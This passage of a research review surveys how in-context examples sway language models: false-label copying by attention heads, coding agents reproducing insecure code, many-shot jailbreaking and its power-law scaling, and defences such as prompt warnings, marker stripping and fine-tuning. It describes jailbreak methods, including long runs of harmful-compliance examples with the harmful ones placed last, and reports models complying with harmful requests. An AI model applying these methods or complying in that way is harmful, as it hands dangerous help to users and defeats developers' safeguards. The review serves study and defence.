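| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

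GPT-J recovered about 10 points with false labels and lost only 1.5 with correct ones. A 16-point gap remained between the two kinds of prompt, so some of the harm from false labels occurred before the late layers. The claim that a model has the right answer and then replaces it therefore fits only some of GPT-J's errors.

GPT-NeoX, the largest of the models, improved by less than the standard error of each figure, which was about 1.5 points. The choice of layer may partly explain this, since cutting the model at an earlier layer improved its results on 14 of 16 tasks. The wording of the prompt also mattered. When the researchers tried 15 formats for one set of film reviews, GPT-J's accuracy with false labels rose and then fell in only ten.

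Late layers can also make an answer worse when nothing in the prompt is false. Halawi and colleagues report that stopping at the layer where the model's answers to prompts with correct and false demonstrations begin to diverge improved results on most datasets, even when the demonstrations were correct. Some of the overthinking may therefore have little to do with imitating falsehoods.

### The heads that copy false answers

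Each layer contains several attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, weighting some positions more than others. The rest of the layer processes each position separately. When the researchers switched off only the late attention heads in GPT-J, its accuracy with false labels rose to 47.6%, almost as high as when they removed the late layers entirely. Switching off the other late components instead raised it to only 38.0%. Most of the loss of accuracy in the late layers therefore came from information that the heads carried over from earlier in the prompt.

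Halawi and colleagues then looked for heads that, when the new item was a vegetable, gave weight to the labels of earlier vegetables. They scored each head as follows:

score = *S* − *D*/(*k* − 1)

*S* is the weight the head gives to the labels of demonstrations in the same class as the new item, *D* is the weight it gives to all other labels, and *k* is the number of possible labels. With three labels, a head that gives 0.6 to the matching labels and a total of 0.2 to the others scores 0.5. A head that spreads its weight evenly over the three classes scores zero.

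The researchers used only the toy task to pick the five heads in GPT-J with the highest scores, about 1% of the total, and set their outputs to zero. Averaged over the 14 real datasets, the accuracy gap between correct and false demonstrations shrank by 38.9%. Accuracy with correct demonstrations fell by just over one point. Removing five random heads barely narrowed the gap and sometimes widened it.

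On the toy task, the five heads raised the false label's next-word score by an average of 6.5 more than the correct label's, while random sets of five heads showed almost no difference. Halawi and colleagues call the original five false induction heads. Ordinary induction heads find an earlier occurrence of a pattern in the text and copy what came after it.

These five heads are only part of the mechanism, since most of the gap remained without them. The reduction was also smaller, about 15%, when half of the labels were correct. The researchers may have missed other components that copy false labels, and setting a head to zero can disturb a model's calculations in ways unrelated to copying.

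Later work has complicated this account. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied addition examples whose answers were off by one and identified two more groups of heads that help process false demonstrations. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that removing ordinary induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy little more than removing random heads did, while removing heads that carry a compact representation of the task reduced it much more. Copying earlier labels is therefore unlikely to be the main way models learn from examples, even if it explains some of their errors.

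None of this is evidence that a model intends to deceive. The swapped labels followed a consistent rule, and a user who labels every vegetable "sport" might want the model to use the same code. To test whether GPT-J was only learning new names for the classes, Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" on one dataset of film reviews. Given false demonstrations, the model's early layers did better than chance with the original words but not with the letters, so the ordinary meaning of the labels had influenced its early predictions. This is evidence about what the model represents, but it doesn't show what a user would want or whether anything in the model counts as a motive. The experiments also used models of up to 20 billion parameters, so they can't show that much larger models process false examples in the same way.

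### One wrong example among several right ones

Few real prompts would contain 40 wrong answers in a row. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) tests the more ordinary case of a single error. The experiments used four newer models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 8 billion parameters. Two were instruction-tuned versions of Llama. In one task, the model has to work out from examples which arithmetic operation an unknown symbol stands for. If the symbol means addition, most examples would be correct, such as 2 and 5 giving 7, but one might treat it as multiplication and show 3 and 4 giving 12.

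One wrong example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by 58 in the worst case. Accuracy still fell when the prompt also included seven correct examples, and the size of the drop depended on the wrong example's position. When the wrong example turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model had applied that example's wrong operation in 81% of cases for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 71% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama.

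Unlike Halawi's classification tasks, these tasks were impossible without the examples, because the models had to get even the correct rule from the prompt and could not fall back on their training. Jiao and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that detect information in a model's internal numbers, and found traces of both rules in the early and middle layers. Probes alone are weak evidence, because the model might never use the information they detect. But the logit lens also showed both rules competing near the final layer. In one of the last layers, the correct rule had a probability of 0.53 with clean examples. With one wrong example, its probability fell to 0.39, while the wrong rule's rose from zero to 0.22.

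The researchers traced the problem to two groups of attention heads. Heads in the early and middle layers gave too much weight to certain positions in the prompt, and heads in the late layers weakened the model's support for the correct rule. Masking a few of these heads improved performance by more than 10%. The finding resembles Halawi's but places part of the problem earlier in the model.

### Coding agents and insecure code

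Programmers now often give whole tasks to coding agents, which use a language model to read, edit and test files. The existing code then serves as a set of examples, even though nobody chose it for that purpose. *Large language models of code fail at completing code with potential bugs* (Dinh, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) had already examined a similar situation in code completion, where the unfinished program contained a possible bug.

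*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) describes a case in which GPT-3.5 completed a piece of code with the same bug that the code's original programmers had made. The model might have learned the buggy version in training rather than copied it from the prompt. To isolate the effect of the surrounding code, researchers need to give a model the same task twice and change only that code.

In one experiment from *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) had agents running on GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol add a web application to a folder that held unrelated secure applications, unrelated insecure ones, or none. The researchers then attacked the finished program to test its security. Over 96 tasks, insecure applications in the folder lowered the share of correct and secure programs by an average of 3.4% compared with having none,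 while secure applications raised it.

A second experiment used 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects and added two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The researchers removed code from places where a memory-safety flaw had once occurred and asked the agents to rewrite it. Similar code elsewhere in the project was more secure in one task of each pair and less secure in the other. For example, the more secure code might include a check that stops a program from reading beyond the end of its data, while the less secure code omitted it. The share of secure solutions was 35.4% lower on average when the similar code was less secure.

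The two averages can't be compared directly because the 3.4% measures harm against a folder with no examples, while the 35.4% combines the harm of bad examples with the benefit of good ones. When Sun and colleagues compared secure with insecure surrounding code in both experiments, the largest gaps were 12.5% for the web applications and 49.0% for the C and C++ projects. The 49.0% comes from places where human programmers had already made a dangerous mistake, so it probably overstates the effect on routine work.

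Instructions changed the size of the effect but did not remove it. The agents copied more flaws when told to follow the existing style and fewer when told to be careful about security or about the existing code. The new program's security changed little when the neighbouring applications had weaknesses that could not occur in it. These agents seem to have copied particular coding patterns without becoming careless in general. Experiments with false trivia answers test for a wider effect, such as harmful advice.

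The researchers also questioned the agents about their vulnerable solutions in the C and C++ projects. When asked to review the code for bugs, the agents identified their own flaw in 69.9% of cases. This is more direct evidence of unused ability than Chen and colleagues had for Codex, though asking an agent to look for bugs strongly hints that there are some. When asked to explain their choices, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project. An explanation given afterwards may not describe what actually produced the code, but this one agrees with the experiment, in which only the existing code changed.

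## Hundreds of examples set against the model's training

Developers train assistants to be polite and to refuse harmful requests. A prompt with enough examples of rude or harmful replies can bring back the behaviour this training suppressed. Such a prompt is a jailbreak, meaning one that gets a model to do something its developer trained it not to do. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, measured how the effect of the examples grows as their number rises from one to a few hundred.

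Prompts with hundreds of examples became possible only when models could accept long texts. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Anthropic's short summary of the work, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), puts the limit in early 2023 at about 4,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long essay. A year later, some models accepted a million or more.

### Insults and malign personality statements

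The researchers paired 568 harmless questions written by people, such as whether the assistant knew anything about Cantonese opera, with insulting replies. They showed Claude 2.0 a series of these pairs and then a new harmless question. There was no reason to answer the new question rudely, so an insult in the reply almost certainly came from the examples. After about eight examples, more than half of the replies were insulting, and after 256, more than 90% were.

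Another test used yes-or-no questions about malign traits such as psychopathy, narcissism and a belief that the end justifies the means, with demonstrations that gave the answers fitting the trait. When Anil and colleagues put the psychopathy questions to Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, about 128 demonstrations were enough for all five to give the psychopathic answer nearly every time. The insults are better evidence of behavior than these one-word answers, because the model had to write the insults itself.

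The researchers also tested harmful requests in four categories. After four demonstrations of compliance, Claude 2.0 complied with fewer than 1% of new requests in every category. After 205, it complied with 39% to 73%, depending on the category, and the rates showed no sign of levelling off.

Anil and colleagues summarize these results by saying that the method fails completely with five examples and works consistently with 256. Five examples had almost no effect on replies to harmful requests, but the insults had passed the halfway mark at about eight, so five probably had some effect there. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, used the same insult data with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Two judge models rated 98% of its replies appropriate when the prompt had no examples, 58% after four and 3% to 4% after 48. Developers may train models harder against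 dangerous help than against rudeness, which would explain why insults return after fewer examples, but neither experiment tested this.

### The power law

Counting bad replies is a crude measure when they are rare. If a model gives none in 100 attempts, the true rate could be one in a thousand or one in a million. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that the model assigned to a reply of the demonstrated kind, and found that it followed a power law:

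*L* = *C* × *n*^(−α) + *K*

*L* is the expected negative log-probability of the demonstrated behaviour. To estimate it, the researchers take the logarithm of the reply's probability for each test question, reverse the sign and average the results. A reply with a probability of 1 scores zero, and less likely replies score higher.

Here *n* is the number of demonstrations. *C* sets how high the curve starts, since one demonstration gives *L* = *C* + *K*. The exponent α sets how quickly *L* falls as *n* grows. *K* is a floor that *L* approaches but never goes below.

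Suppose, with invented numbers, that *C* is 4, α is 0.5 and *K* is 0. With one demonstration, *L* is 4, so the probability is *e*^(−4), or 1.8%. Because α is 0.5, quadrupling the number of demonstrations halves *L*. The table shows how the probability grows, and what happens if *C* doubles or α halves.

| Demonstrations | *C* = 4, α = 0.5 | *C* = 8, α = 0.5 | *C* = 4, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
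| 1 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 13.5% | 1.8% | 5.9% |
| 16 | 36.8% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| 64 | 60.7% | 36.8% | 24.3% |
| 256 | 77.9% | 60.7% | 36.8% |

Doubling *C* makes the behaviour much rarer at the start, but the model needs only four times as many demonstrations to reach the same probability. In general, when *K* is zero, multiplying *C* by *r* multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by *r*^(1/α). Halving α has a larger effect in long prompts because it squares the number needed, so the model reaches 36.8% after 256 demonstrations instead of 16. If *K* were 1, no number of demonstrations would raise the probability above 36.8%.

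These percentages are geometric means, so they would be lower than an ordinary average if the probabilities varied between questions.

Taking logarithms gives log(*L* − *K*) = log *C* − α log *n*. If *K* is zero, plotting *L* against *n* with logarithmic scales on both axes gives a straight line. The researchers therefore call log *C* the intercept and the effect of α the slope.

The formula has a gap at zero demonstrations, where it makes *L* infinite. Anil and colleagues also tried a bounded version:

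*L* = *C* × (1 + *n*/*n*₀)^(−α) + *K*

Here *L* starts at *C* + *K* when there are no demonstrations, and *n*₀ sets roughly how many demonstrations it takes before *L* falls much. This version matched the psychopathy results well even for short prompts, though the researchers concede that this may be only because of the extra parameter.

Other formulas fit about as well as the power law. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compared both versions of the power law with a logistic curve and a formula based on belief updating. Across seven models from the Gemma and Llama families, all four had an average error of 16% to 17% of the mean probability.

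In small models trained on artificial text, the researchers also fitted each formula to the first 5% of the curve and predicted the rest. The typical error was about 6% for the plain power law, 5% for the belief-updating formula and 11% for the bounded power law. The power law is a useful description of the growth, but its fit alone does not show what happens inside a model. Forecasts far beyond the tested lengths also depend on the choice of formula.

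### Harmless tasks and the same curve

Anil and colleagues found power laws on ordinary tasks too. They tested the base model of Anthropic's Claude 2.0 on six sets of questions that included logic, trivia and common sense. On each set, right answers became more probable along a similar curve as the number of demonstrations grew. They take this as some evidence that a model learns to insult people from examples much as it learns any other task. If so, a defence that blocks the insults could also damage useful learning.

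Their paper includes a simple calculation showing how such a curve could arise. It assumes that one attention head averages summaries of the demonstrations, and that the rest of the model chooses its reply from that average alone. With *n* demonstrations, the average differs from its long-run value by a random error with variance proportional to 1/*n*.

Because the reply's probability is a curved function of the average, errors in opposite directions don't cancel out as they would on a straight line. The remaining error is proportional to the variance, so the expected probability approaches its limit at a rate of 1/*n*, a power law with an exponent of 1. The researchers did not check whether real models work this way, and similar curves can have different causes.

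Harmless examples can also work against a model's training, as when the larger models that Wei and colleagues tested followed flipped labels. But a long run of examples does not overcome every limit of training. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) reports that general language models struggle to learn standard machine-learning tasks from many examples. A model further pretrained on artificial tasks with up to 1,024 examples each became steadily more accurate as the number of examples in its prompt rose from 8 to 1,024. Examples may bring out conduct that a model already knows, such as insulting people, more easily than they teach it an unfamiliar calculation.

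### Larger models and more varied examples

Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family needed fewer examples to reach the same probability of bad behaviour. Anil and colleagues found that the larger models' exponents were higher, so each additional example had more effect. If a small model had an α of 0.25, as in the invented table, and a large one had 0.5, the large model would need 16 examples to reach the level the small one reached with 256.

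Model size does not always change the exponent. On two ordinary benchmarks, one about common misconceptions and one about school mathematics, the researchers fitted an older family of models with a single exponent for all sizes, and only the floor, *K*, varied with size. This formula did not fit the psychopathy questions. Larger models may therefore learn some behaviours faster but not others. Results from 2023 models do not show how far this pattern extends to current models, which were also trained differently.

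The variety of the examples affected how far the behaviour spread. In one test, the final requests all involved deception. Examples of compliance with discrimination requests alone did not make Claude 2.0 comply with the deception requests, but examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception itself. When the researchers left out other categories instead, the effect was usually weaker than with matching examples, but compliance still increased with the number of examples.

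Examples that are all about one topic fit a rule about that topic as well as they fit a general rule to comply. Varied examples make the narrow rules less plausible, because each rule would cover only some of the examples. This could explain why Claude 2.0 also complied on a topic that the examples did not cover. The content of the examples still matters, since Dai and Patel found that harmless and harmful demonstrations of compliance are not interchangeable.

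### What post-training changed

Anil and colleagues measured the curve at several points during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both kinds of training made insults less likely at the start of the curve. The exponent did not fall, so more examples still raised the probability of an insult at much the same rate on the logarithmic scale. *K* did not change noticeably either. The effect is like moving from *C* = 4 to *C* = 8 in the invented table, with α fixed at 0.5. Reinforcement learning had the same effect on deceptive requests.

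The researchers then trained a model to resist bad examples. They gave it prompts with one to ten demonstrations, some good and some bad, and each prompt ended with a good reply to a final question. They tested the model with up to 30 demonstrations. Again, the bad behaviour started from a lower probability, but the exponent barely changed.

With enough training, adding more demonstrations of good replies no longer made a good reply more likely, apparently because the model had already learned to give such replies. Bad examples could still make good replies less likely.

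Reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude 2.0 model gave a similar result for bad examples. Anthropic says that this kind of fine-tuning "merely delayed the jailbreak".

Arora and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different formula. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on harmful requests and three sets of personality questions. By their estimates, instruction tuning lowered the initial probability of unsafe behaviour on all four. With enough examples, though, both versions came to follow them. The finding that training leaves the ability to learn bad behaviour unchanged therefore doesn't depend only on the power law that Anil and colleagues chose.

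### What follows from an unchanged exponent

A higher starting point can be an adequate defence if the prompt cannot grow long enough to overcome it, as Anil and colleagues accept for models with a fixed limit on prompt length. When the exponent α is small, even a modest rise in *C* requires many more examples. With an α of 0.25, for instance, doubling *C* requires 16 times as many.

But developers keep raising the limit on prompt length. Raising it from 4,000 tokens to a million makes room for 250 times as many examples of the same length. With an α of 0.5, that would cancel out a 16-fold increase in *C*. A developer who relies only on raising *C* would have to reconsider the defence whenever the model accepts longer prompts.

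Even if the exponent is unchanged, some suppressed behaviours may not return, however long the prompt. Anil and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Wolf and colleagues that, for any behaviour a model is capable of, some prompt can bring it out, but the result assumes that the model draws ideal inferences from its prompt. A positive *K* would cap the probability of the behaviour, and a test can miss this cap if its prompts are too short for the probability to approach it. The experiments used at most a few hundred examples per prompt.

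The researchers measured insults by tracking the probability of particular written replies, which leaves another doubt. As a model reads more examples, it can get better at predicting the replies' vocabulary and style as well as their rudeness, and either improvement lowers *L*. Some of the slope may therefore come from the model learning vocabulary and style. The counts of insulting replies support the broader finding that bad examples change a model's behavior, but they cannot be used to work out how much each improvement contributes to the exponent.

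Post-training can change more than a starting probability. Arora and colleagues trained small models on text from five artificial sources, then trained them further to favour one. A little supervised fine-tuning mainly changed which source the models initially expected. More of it also made them worse at predicting the other four. Preference optimization altered their predictions for all five sources, and even made them worse at predicting the one they were supposed to favour.

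More recent work gives another reason to think that post-training can change more than the assistant's own replies. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, examined what chat models predict when the next speaker is the user. Even there, post-trained models preferred harmless tasks to harmful ones, while base models had little or no such preference. The effect grew with model size and appeared in several families of open models. The study didn't test whether the preference would survive hundreds of bad examples.

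### Warnings and refusals in the prompt

A defence can also add text to the prompt. Anil and colleagues compared two additions that might protect Claude 2.0 from a long run of bad examples. In one, they put 20 harmful questions with refusals in front of the prompt. In the other, they put a warning before and after the prompt that a question might be meant to trick the model and that it could refuse.

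With 205 bad examples, the unprotected model complied 61% of the time. The refusals reduced this only to 54%, but the warning reduced it to 2%. Twenty refusals may have been too few against 205 bad examples, but the researchers point out that adding more to match each longer prompt would be impractical.

The warning is encouraging because it kept compliance low at every prompt length Anil and colleagues tested, without having to get longer as the number of bad examples grew. It also had a much larger effect than the instruction that Chen and colleagues gave Codex, which had no instruction tuning. But Anil and colleagues did not measure whether the warning also made Claude refuse harmless requests or give less useful answers, which could outweigh the benefit.

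Instructions still help newer models handle harmful requests. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that safety instructions in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, improved how Claude Opus 5 handled such requests on claude.ai. The improvement held for both single questions and conversations with several exchanges. This evidence is indirect, because an ordinary conversation differs from a long series of planted examples.

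### Training that flattened the curve

Ackerman and Panickssery challenged the finding that fine-tuning does not change the exponent. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 4,000 examples. Some showed a long run of insulting or harmful replies followed by an appropriate one. Others were normal conversations and number-sequence tasks, included to preserve the model's ordinary abilities.

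They also tested a defence that needs no training. Chat models use special markers to separate the user's text from the assistant's. A company that hosts a model can remove these markers from whatever a user sends, so that a made-up conversation looks less like a real one. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the two judge models, rated Llama's replies appropriate after the longest run of bad examples in each test, which was 48 for the first three tests and 28 for the last.

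| Test | No defence | Markers removed | Fine-tuned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |
| Harmful requests, first set | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful requests, second set | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful requests, third set | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |

Removing the markers was enough for the harmful requests but not for the insults. With the markers removed, Claude rated 27% of the insult replies appropriate and the other judge, GPT-4 Turbo, rated 46% appropriate, so the size of the improvement on insults is uncertain. The judges agreed closely on the benefit of fine-tuning. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that removing the markers worked partly because this small model had trouble following conversations without them. If they are right, removing them may protect larger models less.

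The insult results also show that the slope alone is a poor measure of safety. Before fine-tuning, the slope was the same with and without the real markers, but the judges approved far more replies without the markers. A developer needs to know how likely a bad reply is at the prompt lengths people use, as well as how quickly that probability grows.

Fine-tuning made the curve for insults almost flat. On two sets of harmful requests, adding bad examples no longer made bad replies more probable. On the remaining set, it still did, but more slowly than before. The researchers projected that about 256 examples might bring the harmful replies back on that set. Such a prompt would contain around 32,000 tokens, four times as many as the model accepted in their experiment.

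The disagreement with Anil and colleagues may come from the length of the training prompts. They trained with no more than ten demonstrations and tested with up to 30, so their tests went beyond the lengths used in training. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on runs of up to 49 harmful replies or 65 insults and tested with no more than 48. Their result shows that training can flatten the curve within the range it covers, but not that the curve stays flat in longer prompts.

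They prefer an explanation based on the variety of their training prompts. Half of the bad training prompts did not use the real markers, and they say that without this variety the resistance did not extend beyond the kinds of examples in the training data. The two experiments also used different models and data. An experiment that varied only the length of the training prompts, and then tested much longer ones, could help settle the matter.

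The researchers checked for side effects more carefully than Anil and colleagues did. In one test, they gave the model strings of ones and zeros with matching strings of the words "even" and "odd", but no instructions, so it had to work out the rule from the examples. With one to 64 examples, the fine-tuned version did almost exactly as well as the original. This is good evidence against a general loss of in-context learning, although the number-sequence tasks in the training data may have protected this particular kind of ability.

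The fine-tuned model also did not become too quick to refuse. On 200 harmless requests that looked suspicious, it refused fewer than before fine-tuning, and it still refused harmful requests. Its scores on a standard conversation test did not differ significantly from the original model's.

The fine-tuned model did worse in long, friendly conversations. When the judges compared replies to real users' conversations, Claude preferred the original model 53% of the time and the fine-tuned one 22%. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were similar. Both models gave appropriate answers, but the fine-tuned one used fewer explanations and lists. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this to the narrow range of normal conversations in their training data and expect a more varied set to help. Their experiment cannot rule out another explanation, that a model trained to disregard bad replies earlier in the prompt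 is also less influenced by good ones.

Another defence changed the model's internal numbers as it read, to mark which text came from the user and which from the assistant. Weak changes did not stop the bad examples from working. Strong changes did, but they also disrupted the model's use of ordinary examples.

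## Harmless and harmful compliance in the same prompt

When every example in a prompt shows an assistant answering a harmful request, a model could learn either that the assistant does whatever the user asks or that harmful requests in particular are acceptable. Dai and Patel separated these two lessons by mixing the harmful examples with harmless ones, in which the assistant helpfully answers an ordinary request.

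The difference matters for everyday prompts because almost every useful set of demonstrations shows an assistant complying. If models learned the first lesson, 50 examples of good customer service would make a model more willing to answer a harmful request.

### Three hypotheses

Let *b* be the number of harmless examples in the prompt, *h* the number of harmful ones, and *P* the probability that the model complies with a new harmful request. The three hypotheses differ on what *P* depends on.

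Under the total-count hypothesis, *P* = *f*(*b* + *h*) for some function *f*, so a harmless example has the same effect as a harmful one. Under the harmful-count hypothesis, *P* = *f*(*h*), because the model already answers harmless requests and more examples of this would not change its behavior. Under the joint-count hypothesis, *P* = *f*(*b*, *h*), so both numbers matter and may carry different weights. Harmless examples could then raise *P*, which Dai and Patel call amplification, or lower it, which they call dilution.

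Suppose a prompt contains 32 harmful examples and someone adds 32 harmless ones.

| Hypothesis | Predicted compliance with the mixed prompt |
|---|---|
| Total count | The same as with 64 harmful examples |
| Harmful count | The same as with the original 32 |
| Joint count, amplification | Higher than with the original 32 |
| Joint count, dilution | Lower than with the original 32 |

The joint-count formula includes the other two as special cases, so Dai and Patel tested the two narrower formulas first and turned to the joint one only where those failed.

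### The prompts

The researchers used four open models: Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, Gemma-4-31B from Google, OLMo-3.1-32B from the Allen Institute for AI and GPT-OSS-20B from OpenAI. The last number in each name is the model's approximate size in billions of parameters. They presented the examples as earlier exchanges in the conversation, normally with the harmless ones first and the harmful ones last. They cut each example to 2,000 characters to reduce differences in length.

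Most of the harmless examples came from a collection of general conversations. To check that subject or style did not explain the results, Dai and Patel also tried harmless requests on topics close to safety and rewritten versions of the harmful requests. The rewrites kept the original sentence structure but asked for something innocent, such as instructions for building a PC.

Each model answered the 1,404 harmful test requests twice, with a different random selection of examples each time, and the refusal classifier WildGuard labelled the replies.

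### Whether only the total matters

For the first test, Dai and Patel fixed the total at 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 examples and varied the harmful share from none to all in steps of a quarter. The total-count hypothesis predicts the same compliance rate for all five shares. A chi-squared test gives the probability of differences at least as large as those observed if the true rates were equal. Because they ran six tests per model, they rejected the hypothesis only if this probability was below 0.05/6, or 0.0083.

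Llama, Gemma and OLMo complied more often as the share of harmful examples rose. The tests covered every combination of these three models, three sources of harmless examples and six total numbers of examples. The hypothesis failed in 53 of the 54 tests, and the exception was OLMo with four examples.

GPT-OSS-20B hardly responded to the examples, so the case against the total-count hypothesis is weaker for this model. The hypothesis failed at four of the six totals when the harmless examples were general conversations, at two when they were safety-related requests, and at none when they were rewrites. Dai and Patel reject it for all four models, but for GPT-OSS-20B the rejection depends on which harmless examples are used. The rewrites match the harmful examples most closely in style and length, so some of the difference with general conversations may come from style or length rather than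 harm.

An altered copy of GPT-OSS-20B wrote the compliant replies in all the examples, so their style was probably close to the model's own. Unfamiliar writing is therefore unlikely to explain the model's resistance.

### What the harmless examples add

The second test kept the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32 and varied the number of harmless ones, all from general conversations. Dai and Patel fitted a logistic regression to the results:

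log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = β₀ + β₁ log(*h* + 1) + β₂ log(*b* + 1)

The fraction *P*/(1 − *P*) is the odds of compliance, which are 1 when the model complies half the time and 0.25 when it complies a fifth of the time. The coefficient β₁ measures the effect of harmful examples, and β₂ measures the effect of harmless ones. Under the harmful-count hypothesis, β₂ is zero. A positive β₂ means amplification, and a negative β₂ means dilution.

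If the logarithms are natural, going from no harmless examples to *b* of them multiplies the odds of compliance by (*b* + 1)^β₂. For Llama, β₂ is −0.178, so 31 harmless examples multiply the odds by 32^(−0.178), or about 0.54. A compliance rate of 50% would fall to 35%, and one of 20% to 12%. Each doubling of *b* + 1 lowers the odds by 12%, so the first harmless example has as much effect as going from 15 examples to 31.

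| Model | Compliance without examples | β₂ | Odds multiplied by, with 31 harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | 0.50 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | 1.12 |

The evidence for dilution in Llama and Gemma is overwhelming. The OLMo results are consistent with the harmful-count hypothesis. The reported p-value of 0.11 implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.91 to 1.01 for the last column, so any effect of harmless examples on OLMo is small. The amplification in GPT-OSS-20B (p = 0.011) would just pass a threshold corrected for testing four models, but it is a slight change to a low rate. Dai and Patel suggest that OpenAI may have trained this model against long runs of harmful examples but not against mixtures, though they could not check this.

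In one case, dilution more than offset the harmful examples. With 16 harmful and 48 harmless examples, Llama's compliance was 10.5 points lower than with no examples. The total-count hypothesis cannot easily explain this, and neither can the harmful-count hypothesis unless harmful examples somehow lower Llama's compliance.

The regression assumes that harmless examples have the same proportional effect on the odds whether the prompt has 8 harmful examples or 32, which may not be true of real models.

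### Why harmless examples might strengthen refusals

The general conversations had almost nothing to do with safety, yet they made Llama and Gemma refuse more. Dai and Patel suggest that ordinary helpful exchanges bring out the persona the model acquired in post-training, a helpful and harmless assistant. Refusing harmful requests is part of that persona even when no example shows a refusal.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) gives this reading some indirect support. It measured how closely a model's internal activations matched its default assistant persona over long simulated conversations. Models stayed close to the persona when the user wanted help with coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. If the persona explanation is right, the subject of the harmless examples should matter, and emotional conversations might dilute the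 effect of the harmful examples less than spreadsheet requests would. Dai and Patel's three sources don't include this comparison.

A single harmless exchange can have a similar effect in commercial models. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) had nine of these models answer a neutral factual question before asking them for an unfavourable opinion about a type of institution. Answering the factual question first lowered their willingness to give the opinion by 17.8 points on average. However, such opinion questions are much milder than Dai and Patel's test requests.

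A simpler explanation is that harmless examples lengthen the prompt, which may weaken the influence of everything in it. The fall in Llama's compliance below its starting rate counts against this, since weakening the harmful examples should only bring compliance back towards that rate. But that evidence is from Llama, and prompt length could still explain part of the effect in Gemma. Adding the same amount of text with no assistant in it, such as encyclopedia articles, would help distinguish the two explanations.

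### The effect of each training stage

Most developers release only a finished model, but OLMo's download page, *Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct*, lists separate versions saved after supervised fine-tuning, after preference optimization and after the final reinforcement learning. Each stage starts from the previous version, so Dai and Patel could repeat the second test on all three.

After supervised fine-tuning, β₂ was +0.092, so 31 harmless examples multiplied the odds of harmful compliance by about 1.4. This version had learned something like the first lesson, that the assistant does what users ask. After preference optimization, β₂ was −0.011, no longer distinguishable from zero. Reinforcement learning lowered compliance overall but left β₂ almost unchanged at −0.012.

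The reported p-values imply that the gap between the first two coefficients is about ten times its standard error. Their difference in significance alone would not show that they are far apart, because a result that passes a significance test can be close to one that fails it.

Dai and Patel call preference optimization the critical stage in their abstract and the essential one in their results, but in summing up the finding they say only that it coincides with the change. The more cautious wording is better because the stage alters many things at once, and the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered. The change can't simply be due to safety examples first appearing at this stage, at least if OLMo 3.1 follows the OLMo 3 recipe described in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). In that recipe, one collection of requests that a model should not fully answer supplies 10,957 of the 2.1 million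 fine-tuning examples and 2,203 of the 150,000 preference pairs. The form of the training may matter more than its subject, since only the preference pairs include answers to avoid.

A model that ignores harmless examples is not necessarily safer in other respects. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on harmful requests with no examples in the prompt. Preference optimization raised its rate of unsafe answers, and reinforcement learning did not bring it back down to its level after supervised fine-tuning. On one set of requests, the rate rose from 4.8% after fine-tuning to 9.8% in the final model. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) found that preference optimization also gave the older OLMo 2 a new tendency to comply with some harmful requests. So preference optimization may make refusals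 both less sensitive to harmless examples and less frequent.

These results all come from one family of models, OLMo. The finished Llama and Gemma models show dilution, which OLMo doesn't show at any stage, so their training must have had a different effect. Without intermediate versions of Llama and Gemma, nobody outside Meta and Google can tell at which stage the difference arose.

### The pull of the latest examples

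The order of the examples mattered almost as much as the mix. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) cites earlier work in which reordering the same demonstrations raised or lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks by about 15%. Dai and Patel tried five orders with 32 harmless and 32 harmful examples. Llama, Gemma and OLMo complied most when all the harmful examples came last, and less when the two kinds were alternated or shuffled. They complied least when the harmful examples came first or sat between two halves of the harmless ones, with little difference between those two orders.

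Putting the harmful examples last rather than first made a difference of 35 points for Gemma, 19 for Llama and 13 for OLMo. GPT-OSS-20B's results again changed little, with all five orders within a point or two of each other.

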